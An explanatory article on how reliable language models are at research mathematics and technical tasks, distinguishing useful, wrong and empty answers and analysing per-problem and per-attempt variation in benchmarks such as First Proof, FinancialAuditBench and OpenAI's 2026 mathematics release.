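# The reliability of language models in technical problem-solving: useful advances and plausible but empty answers

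## What counts as a useful, a wrong and an empty answer?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People now use these programs for technical work that used to require a specialist, such as proving theorems, repairing software and planning laboratory experiments. The results are uneven. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. The next month, some 30 experts refereed 39 machine-written solutions for First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the referees repeatedly complained that the solutions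 covered routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by merely citing "standard arguments".

### Tokens, harnesses and attempts

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A ten-page proof takes several thousand such steps.

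The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Many current models are also reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then explained line by line how a sugar cube fits, in the same form an explanation of the right answer would take. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

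For long tasks, developers put a model inside a harness, which is software that calls the model many times, splits up the work and checks the results. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues built one for open mathematical problems and describe it in *ProofCouncil* (2026). One copy of a model writes and revises a proof while a second copy criticises each version. The writer can also query other models or request a computation. Every third round, a fresh critic with no memory of the discussion replaces the old one, and the harness returns a proof as solved only when a fresh critic accepts it. On nine First Proof problems, referees passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions with at most minor revisions. When the model that writes its proofs was instead queried once per problem, four solutions passed, and the cost was about $12 a problem instead of $350. Liu reports a starker difference with a harness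 that Liu helped to build. GPT-6 Astra found no new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry when guided by an expert, but inside the harness it found one in 20 hours without guidance. Liu selected that case, so it shows what a harness can add but not how often.

An attempt is one complete run on a problem, from the prompt to the final answer, whether it takes one model call or hundreds. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together.

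### One problem, six answers

A useful answer is correct, addresses the question the asker meant, and gives the asker something they lacked. A wrong answer's conclusion depends on a specific false claim or invalid step. An empty answer reads like a solution but does not do what was asked, even if every sentence in it is true.

Suppose a student sets this problem: Let S(n) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². Prove a bound on S(n) that holds for all n. The student wants one fixed number that S(n) never exceeds. Checking individual cases can't prove such a bound, because the sums grow with every term. The decisive step, meaning the difficult part on which the result depends, is to show that the total of the later terms stays small however many there are. The six answers below are invented to illustrate the types, and the first is useful.

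> For k ≥ 2 we have 1/k² < 1/(k(k − 1)) = 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. When we add these inequalities for k = 2, …, n, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave 1 − 1/n. So S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n < 2 for all n.

The next answer is wrong.

> For k ≥ 2 we have 1/k² ≤ 1/2ᵏ. The numbers 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … add up to 1/2. So S(n) ≤ 3/2 for all n.

Its first inequality holds for k = 2, 3 and 4 but fails at k = 5, because 1/25 is larger than 1/32. The conclusion is also false, because S(7) is about 1.512. Still, the answer contains a real idea, comparing the terms with numbers whose total is known, and a student who spots the error could repair the argument.

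The remaining four answers are empty. One restates the problem.

> The terms of S(n) are positive and shrink rapidly. To bound S(n), it is enough to control the terms after the first. Their total stays below 1, however many we include. Hence S(n) < 2 for all n.

All of this is true, but the third sentence only restates the claim to be proved, with 1 subtracted from both sides. Another answer has a phrase in place of the same missing step.

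> Since S(n + 1) − S(n) = 1/(n + 1)² > 0, the sums increase strictly: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 5/4, S(3) = 49/36. A standard argument shows that the terms after the first contribute less than 1. Hence S(n) < 2 for all n.

A standard argument does exist here, and a textbook author might be entitled to leave it out, but the student asked for exactly that argument. In a research problem, the same phrase may appear where nobody knows an argument.

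Then there is the answer to an easier question.

> S(n) has n terms, and none of them exceeds 1. So S(n) ≤ n for all n.

An answer can give a complete and correct proof of a bound for all n and still not give the student the fixed number they wanted, because the bound grows with n. The wording of the problem permits such a bound, but no student would have meant to ask for one. An answer can also prove a special case and present it as the general result.

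> Theorem. S(n) < 2 for all n. Proof. Each sum is larger than the one before, and S(10) = 1.5497… So S(1), …, S(10) all lie below 2. ∎

The heading covers infinitely many sums, but the proof covers only ten, so the answer is empty. Adding the single line "and therefore every S(n) lies below 2" would make it wrong instead, because that step is invalid.

### Empty is not the same as false

Each of these patterns appears in lists of model errors. *BrokenMath* (2025) uses the term "overgeneralization" for a proof that treats specific cases and then concludes that the result holds in general. The error list in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes circular reasoning and vague argument. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), unsupported inference was the most frequent error among models working without outside reference material, and the list has a separate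 entry for reasoning about a narrower problem. All these lists group gaps and substitutions with false statements, such as an inequality pointing the wrong way. First Proof's four grades, which run from "essentially flawless" to rejection, do not separate them either.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, come closer to the distinction. They use the term "premise smuggling" for asserting a non-trivial claim as background knowledge in a proof, without derivation or citation. They found at least one such claim in each of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker and older model than today's best, but confirmed no invented citations. One proof relied on a statement that it introduced as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the statement was false and concerned the very point that the question tested.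 An unproved step may also be true without the answer having established it, but if the step is false, the answer is wrong as well as unsupported.

The clearest evidence that empty answers are a separate failure from wrong ones comes from 30 open problems that Schmitt and colleagues collected from researchers and gave to ProofCouncil. Of the 21 outputs the researchers commented on, five were complete solutions, two looked promising but still needed checking, and eight contained useful partial progress. Four had no apparent errors but made little progress, and two correctly solved an easier version of the problem. No researcher reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was false. Counting false proofs would therefore have revealed no failures, although six of the 21 outputs left the researchers about where they had started. The researchers' comments are a less strict test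 than formal refereeing, and some of the four outputs that made little progress may have admitted that the problem remained open. An answer that admits this is an abstention, which wastes far less of the reader's time than an empty answer.

The same pattern appears outside mathematics. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to design DNA constructs for laboratory experiments. One task required five constructs. Of the 39 sets submitted, 38 had four correct constructs, but none included the fifth, a control needed to distinguish between two explanations of the experiment's result. In office work, the pattern is called "workslop", which researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work, but lacks the substance" to advance the task (reported in Fortune, 2025).

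The same correct answer can be useful to one person and not to another. Liu notes that Erdős problem 397, one of those for which AI systems produced proofs in early 2026, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Mathematicians learned little new from the proof, though it might have helped someone preparing for the test.

### Variation between problems and between attempts

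People may call a model unreliable because it solves some problems and not others, or because it solves a problem on one attempt and fails at the same problem on another. Suppose two models each succeed in half of all attempts at a set of ten problems. Model A solves five of the problems every time and never solves the other five. Model B has an even chance of solving each problem at each attempt. Their scores are identical, but a user could learn which problems to give A, and could get B to solve nearly any of the ten by asking often enough and checking the answers.

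A standard identity in statistics separates the two. Write p for the chance that an attempt at a given problem succeeds, and m for the average of p over all problems. Then

m(1 − m) = (variance of p across problems) + (average of p(1 − p)).

The left side is the total variation in success and failure. The first term on the right is variation between problems, and the second is variation between attempts at one problem. Both imaginary models have a total of 0.25, all of it in the first term for A and in the second for B. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this decomposition to tests of language models, and Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured the parts across many tests. Wang found that variation between attempts was typically the larger part when two models were compared on the same questions.

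Real models fall between A and B. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to translate 581 programming problems into precise formal specifications in each of three runs. Its scores were similar (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but it did not solve the same problems each time. It solved 75.6% of the 581 at least once (pass@3) and only 34.8% all three times (pass^3). With the same average, a model of type A would score about 57% on both measures, and a model of type B would score about 92% and 18%.

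How well one result predicts the next depends on this mixture. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each task. The table covers the 25 tasks that involved conversation with a simulated employee. Its last two columns, calculated from Rupawalla's published rates, give the chance that a second attempt at the same task passes, depending on whether the first passed or failed.

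| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed never / sometimes / always | Second attempt passes, after a pass | Second attempt passes, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 / 9 / 5 | 85% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 / 16 / 2 | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 / 18 / 1 | 56% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 / 22 / 0 | 44% | 32% |

If Sol passes a task once, that is good evidence that it will pass the same task again. For Grok, one pass raises the estimated chance only from 36.5% to 44%. These figures are rough because they come from 25 tasks, but the models differ widely. A pass is much weaker evidence about a different task, where the best guess stays near the model's average.

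Even that average can mislead about a particular problem. In the cloning tests of Sivakumar and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 30.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the worst, 8.6%. One task asked for the smallest set of constructs that would resolve a discrepancy. Flash passed in three of five attempts. Astra failed all five because it designed eight constructs each time when four were enough. On a task about recoding a gene with minimal edits, Astra passed five times and Flash never passed. Someone who had seen only the first task would have ranked Flash above Astra, the reverse of their overall order.

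Published successes are also selected. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a person who sends a system hundreds or perhaps thousands of prompts on an open problem and selects the final argument. A reader who sees only that argument cannot work out the success rate. The 372 families of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 can be judged against the number of problems its model had attempted, which Liu puts at about 4,000. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao calls for this kind of context in any statement about what AI can do in mathematics. His template has blanks for the tools, the expense, the human supervision, the tasks, the success rate and the quality of the result.

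An embarrassing failure is an equally weak guide to what a model can do. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, calculates that a task an agent solves in one run out of ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of staying unsolved through eight runs. The study's baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs, but it might solve some of them if given more. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Tmax-9B passed about 55% of single attempts at one set of computer-terminal tasks, but solved 84% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Failures can also come from the test itself. Anthropic's guide warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

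## What has the same model produced across many research problems?

To measure how often a model succeeds at research mathematics, testers have to choose the problems before the model sees them and count failures as well as successes. First Proof did both in its second batch, in June 2026. Three of the four systems tested ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the results also show where that model succeeded and failed on a fixed set of problems.

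### Three systems built on one model

Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten. Two other candidates were dropped at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model found a reference that almost settled it. Because the batch leaves out problems that were easy for models available that spring, a score on it probably understates how often a model would solve a random research question.

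First Proof ran the tests itself. Each system had up to 24 hours to produce one solution per problem without human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. ProofCouncil and Moonshot, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), called GPT-5.5 Pro many times. Momus, a harness from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without a solution to Problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade.

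Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The top two grades, "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", counted as passes. A solution with a mathematical gap could earn minor revisions only if the referee felt sure that a specialist could fix the gap without a second review. Poor writing and missing citations could not lower a correct proof below that grade. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions, and First Proof rejected 19.

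| Problem | Human effort, by the authors' account | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | Moonshot | ProofCouncil | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the theorem it adapts | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | No estimate | reject | reject | minor | reject |
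| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | reject | reject | flawless | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months | flawless | flawless | none | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | No estimate | reject | major | reject | reject |
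| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No estimate | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | major | reject | major | reject |

Seven problems had at least one passing solution. The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro mostly passed and failed on the same ones. All three passed on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, and none passed on 4, 8 or 10. On the nine problems that all three answered, 14 of their 27 solutions passed. All three had the same result on seven of those nine problems, compared with about two expected if each solution had had that same chance of passing whatever the problem.

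The same problems were easy for other systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four more systems on this batch, which had four, six, seven and ten passes. The weakest of the four passed on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, the only problems on which all three GPT-5.5 Pro systems had passed. The totals are not comparable with First Proof's, because models judged the proofs and some searches continued beyond a first run, but the problems' order of difficulty is similar.

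The time people needed does not explain that order. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on Problem 6, yet GPT-5.5 Pro on its own and Moonshot each wrote an essentially flawless solution. Larry Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, but no system made substantial progress.

How close a problem is to published work explains more of the results. Problem 2 adapts a theorem that Richard Schwartz had proved and published about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. All three passing solutions translated the published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed it line by line in places, even using the same labels, and never cited it. The referees thought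 a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the proof was correct and it passed.

### When the same model divides on a problem

Systems that shared a model got different results only on Problems 3 and 5. Problem 5 is whether a heat equation with random forcing, and an extra push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero, can have more than one long-run statistical state. The three authors needed ergodic theory, which studies long-run behaviour, and delicate estimates from another specialty, and none of them knew both.

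ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one such state, using a different argument from the authors'. It showed that any outcome with probability zero in the long-run state of the simpler equation, which lacks the extra push, still has probability zero at any later time when the push is added. Uniqueness then follows from classical theory. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

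GPT-5.5 Pro on its own also claimed a complete proof of uniqueness, but it relied on a published theorem that holds for almost every starting point and quoted it as holding for every starting point. That difference is what makes the problem hard, and the referees noted that a non-specialist would have trouble finding the error. Moonshot listed several conditions that would each imply uniqueness and acknowledged that it had not established any of them for this equation. The three systems returned a new proof, a wrong answer and something close to an abstention.

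ProofCouncil won on Problem 3 with a narrower result than the other two systems attempted. The problem asks for which values of p a weighted average of random zeros and ones, each equal to one with probability p, is at least p with probability at least p. The full answer is unknown. The inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the authors' own argument, which uses a partly solved conjecture in combinatorics, proves it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find the connection to that conjecture. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and the second family appears to be new. The other two systems tried to prove it for the whole range up to 1/3, and each relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of GPT-5.5 Pro's lemmas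 would settle an open conjecture.

Solutions with the same grade can also differ greatly in quality. On Problem 4, First Proof rejected all four solutions. ProofCouncil's went somewhat beyond the existing literature and was clearly labeled as not reaching the result. Moonshot's proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts, so it was an empty answer to the question. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own deduced the result from a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, and Momus's solution began with two false inequalities. A mathematician could have built on ProofCouncil's solution but would have lost time on the other three.

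### Newer models and a penalty for wrong answers

First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, still allowed one attempt per problem but gave incorrect answers negative scores, to encourage systems to return nothing when they had no proof (First Proof, 2026). Thirty reviewers graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The ten problems were again unpublished, now with human proofs of up to 12 pages.

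GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, which had switched to Astra as its main model, solved nine. Humanize is a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It solved none of the problems, and all its submissions contained major errors. Its reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

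First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists two more participating systems: MerLean, a harness that also runs on Astra, and Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5. Siege left some problems unanswered, which the new scoring was meant to encourage.

Every problem in this batch was solved by at least one system, whereas no system solved Problem 4 in June. A system with a lower total must therefore have solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed. The strongest system overall was again not the strongest on every problem, even though it could call the same model as two of its competitors.

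The totals for OpenAI's model alone rose from five in June to seven in October, on different problems. Ten problems are too few to measure the size of that gain well. A count of correct proofs also leaves out the quality of citations and exposition, which were scored separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, against seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

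### Hundreds of results, thousands of attempts

Results on twenty problems, all with known and fairly short proofs, are weak evidence of how models perform on open problems in general. OpenAI has tried models on far more than twenty open problems, but for some time it published only successes. In the summer of 2026, it presented *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* as "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without reaching a solution.

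In its next release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and said it had given its internal model about 4,000. That is a result for roughly one problem in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed.

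Despite the low rate, some results were major. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing part of that region. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). This result has a computer-checked proof, as do 42% of the 372.

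The most famous result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing than the rest. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The most famous result is therefore a poor guide to what a typical run can do.

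On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

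Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, were found to be faulty, but that count covers only the first four days, when outside mathematicians had barely begun to read them. Some manuscripts also depend on others. For example, a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the same release, so it fails if either of them does.

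Much less is known about the other 3,600 or so problems. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all of them successes, and outsiders cannot run the model. The published record does not show what the model typically returned when it failed. It may have reported that it had no solution, or it may have produced thousands of proofs, presented as correct, that OpenAI's checks then rejected. The success rate would be 9% in both cases, but a mathematician using such a model on a new problem would have a very different experience in each.

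The phrase "a single prompt to a single agent" describes how a successful attempt ran, but not how many such attempts the problem had received.

### What a fuller count of failures looks like

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is a smaller record that fills part of this gap. In December 2025 the team gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, 700 problems that an online database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. The "open" label is weak evidence of difficulty, because it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

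Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language, and this checker marked 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then read those 212. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
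| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 answers with valid mathematics, 50 (the middle row) solved a problem that Erdős almost certainly did not mean to pose, often a trivial one. These are empty answers by the definition used here, but some resulted from faulty problem statements, which had either lost a condition in transcription or been wrong in Erdős's own papers.

More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and nobody had given Aletheia the database's explanation of which one applied. In number theory, for instance, "convolution" can mean either of two ways of combining sequences, and a question that is hard under one meaning may be easy under the other.

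Such answers took much work to recognise. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial version of Problem 75, and the database had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper. Feng and colleagues found this kind of investigation, and the search for earlier solutions, the longest and most arduous step of the project. The number of good answers kept falling as this work continued. At one point the team counted nine new solutions found by the agent alone, but the final count was five.

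The five new results are complete solutions to two problems and solutions to parts of three others. In three of the remaining eight good answers, the model rediscovered published solutions, and in the other five it pointed to solutions already in the literature. The team's experts thought none of the new results would make a research paper on its own, and compared some to exercises for graduate students.

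The system is a year old, and its results are far weaker than the ones OpenAI released ten months later. The study is useful because it reports the system's failures, which readers would not have seen if DeepMind had published only the 13 good answers. Nobody graded the 488 responses that the automatic checker filtered out, and some of them may have been correct. At least 13 of the 700 responses, or about 2%, were therefore correct answers to the intended question.

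### Why these records do not measure luck

In all of this evidence, results vary from problem to problem. The pattern is clearest in First Proof's second batch, where one model, used in three different ways, gave passing answers to nearly the same problems each time. The evidence gives almost no indication of whether the model would solve the same problems on another attempt, because each system's record contains at most one final answer per problem.

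One attempt at each of many problems is enough to estimate the total variation in the previous section's identity, but not to separate variation between problems from variation between attempts at the same problem. A problem the model always solves and one it solved by luck both appear in the record as one pass.

Astra's score of seven out of ten fits both extremes described there. If Astra always solves those seven problems and never solves the other three, a second run would reproduce the same ten outcomes. If it has a 70% chance on every problem, a second run would have less than a 1% chance of doing so. On average, it would solve about two of the three problems it had missed and fail on about two of the seven it had solved.

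Comparing systems that share a model helps only a little. Their agreement in June suggests that there were several problems GPT-5.5 Pro would either reliably solve or reliably fail to solve. The systems differed on others, including Problem 5. ProofCouncil may have solved it because its cycle of criticism and revision led to a better idea, or because that run happened to find one. If it was luck, GPT-5.5 Pro alone might find the same proof on another run, and ProofCouncil might miss it. Luck could also explain the two extra problems ProofCouncil solved in October, since it could have solved more problems on a single run even if its harness made no difference.

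With thousands of problems, even a little luck would matter. If a second attempt at each of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result had a 2% chance of success, the same model would produce about 70 more results. People would probably take them as a sign of progress, and nothing in the published record could show otherwise.

Repeating the attempts would tell the two imaginary versions of Astra apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved problems that runs each model four times on every problem. If Astra always solved seven problems and never solved the other three, every problem would show four passes or four failures. If it had a 70% chance on each, only about a quarter would.

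## How much do results change when the same problem is set again?

When testers give a model the same set of problems several times, its overall score usually changes by only a few points, but many individual results change. On a set of audit tasks from September 2026, the best model passed 69% of its attempts, but two attempts at the same task had different outcomes about one time in five.

### Counting successes over several attempts

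Suppose a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, for any k up to n, imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of the C(n, k) possible draws, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

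pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages each of them over all the tasks.

If a task has six successes in eight attempts and k is 4, there are 70 possible draws of four attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every draw includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Fifteen of the draws contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

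Raising a task's observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates, on average, the chance that a model succeeds in all four of four attempts (pass^4). For a task solved in 6 of 8 attempts, this method gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The error is clearest with one attempt per task. Each observed rate is then 0 or 1, and raising it to the fourth power changes nothing, so the estimate of pass^4 equals the ordinary success rate.

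The two measures come from different uses of models. *SPoC* (2019), a study of turning informal descriptions into programs, counted the problems for which a system found an acceptable program within a fixed number of trials. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) called this measure pass@k and used the estimator above to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one working program in 100 attempts was about 39%. As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the attempt that worked. Programmers can do that with good tests, but it usually isn't possible for someone reading 100 proofs in ordinary English.

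Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) later proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure how often a model succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. They proposed it for customer service, where an airline can't send a passenger eight different responses and let the passenger find the right one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of simulated shop requests on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts.

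### Eight attempts at the same audit

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work that accounting firms usually assign to junior auditors. In each of 45 tasks, the model received an invented company's records and a spreadsheet template. It had to trace amounts to the evidence, do the calculations and write down its conclusions. An attempt passed only if it met every applicable item on a checklist averaging about ten items. Each model made eight independent attempts at each task.

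Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 0.69. Its rate of solving a task on all eight attempts (pass^8) was 0.44, and its rate of solving a task at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) was 0.87. If its chance of success were 0.69 on every task, these figures would have been about 0.05 and 0.9999. Some tasks were therefore much easier for Opus than others.

With eight attempts per task, pass^8 is the share of tasks that the model passed every time, and 1 − pass@8 is the share that it never passed. Opus passed 20 of the 45 tasks (44%) every time and never passed six (13%). It had mixed results on the other 19 (42%), passing 59% of its attempts. The table gives the same breakdown for six of the models. Its last column is the chance that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes, which is pass@2 minus pass^2. The task counts and the last column follow from the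 rates that Huang and colleagues published.

| Model | Single attempt | pass^8 | pass@8 | Tasks passed never / sometimes / always | Two attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 6 / 19 / 20 | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 8 / 23 / 14 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 16 / 21 / 8 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 11 / 28 / 6 | 29% |
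| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 19 / 26 / 0 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 25 / 12 / 8 | 11% |

"Always" here means eight times out of eight, which doesn't guarantee success on every future attempt. A model with a 0.69 chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it all eight times about one time in twenty. The rate at which pass^k falls as k grows is a better guide to what would happen with more attempts. For Opus, it drops from 0.69 at k = 1 to 0.50 at k = 4, but only to 0.44 at k = 8, so there is probably a set of tasks that Opus can nearly always do. Fable's single-attempt rate is only three points lower, but its pass^k is still falling by about three points per extra attempt at k = 8. Fable would probably fail some of the 14 tasks it passed every time at least once if it made more attempts.

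Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ even more, although they would tie on an ordinary score. Gemini is closer to the imaginary model A described earlier, and Kimi to model B. Gemini passed eight tasks on every attempt. Kimi had no such tasks, but it passed 26 at least once, compared with 20 for Gemini.

Most of the models, including Astra, ran at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting, Astra passed 71% of its attempts, so the table doesn't rank the models at their best.

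Many of the failures were also near misses. Opus met 96% of the checklist items on average, and every model met more than 85%. If Opus had an independent 96% chance of meeting each of ten items, it would pass about 66% of its attempts, close to its actual rate. One overlooked item can therefore turn a pass into a fail. That is still serious in an audit, where the overlooked item may be the error the auditor was supposed to find.

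Scores vary much more on other tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), models operated business software and earned partial credit for the steps they completed, so one small slip could not turn a nearly perfect result into a zero. The testers restored the software to the same starting state before every run. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model still scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

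### What further attempts add

A second attempt raises Opus's chance of passing an audit task at least once from 0.69 to 0.79, but six more attempts raise it only to 0.87. The model passes most of the tasks it can do fairly often within the first few attempts, so the remaining tasks are increasingly ones it can do only rarely or not at all.

Older results from research-level mathematics follow the same pattern. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 problems from the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test twice, once in OpenAI's web app and once through Epoch's own software. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six problems each time and eight in total, so two of the six it solved in each run went unsolved in the other. Even 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved only 46% of the problems in the wider test, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach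 for today's models*. Newer models score far higher.

*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* compares 11 attempts by the same model at one research problem with the seven steps of the official solution. Bartosz Naskręcki, who had contributed the problem to FrontierMath, wrote the comparison with the help of an AI coding tool. Each attempt received one point for every step it fully discovered and half a point for every step it partially discovered. One attempt found all seven steps and the correct answer, while the other ten scored between 0.5 and 4.5 out of 7.

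All 11 attempts began in much the same way and at least partly found the first two steps. Only the successful attempt fully found the last step, a symmetry that cancels most of the calculation. Of the ten failures, two gave zero as the answer, three gave estimates between 6% and 7% too high, and five submitted programs that didn't produce the right number. These attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed again, because one success in 11 is compatible with a true chance from below 1% to about 40%.

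### Why the average barely moves

*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 on the same tasks five times. Its score on a 100-point quality index averaged 67.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the model passed the formal checks on 15 in every run, failed them on one in every run, and passed in some runs but failed in others on the remaining 16.

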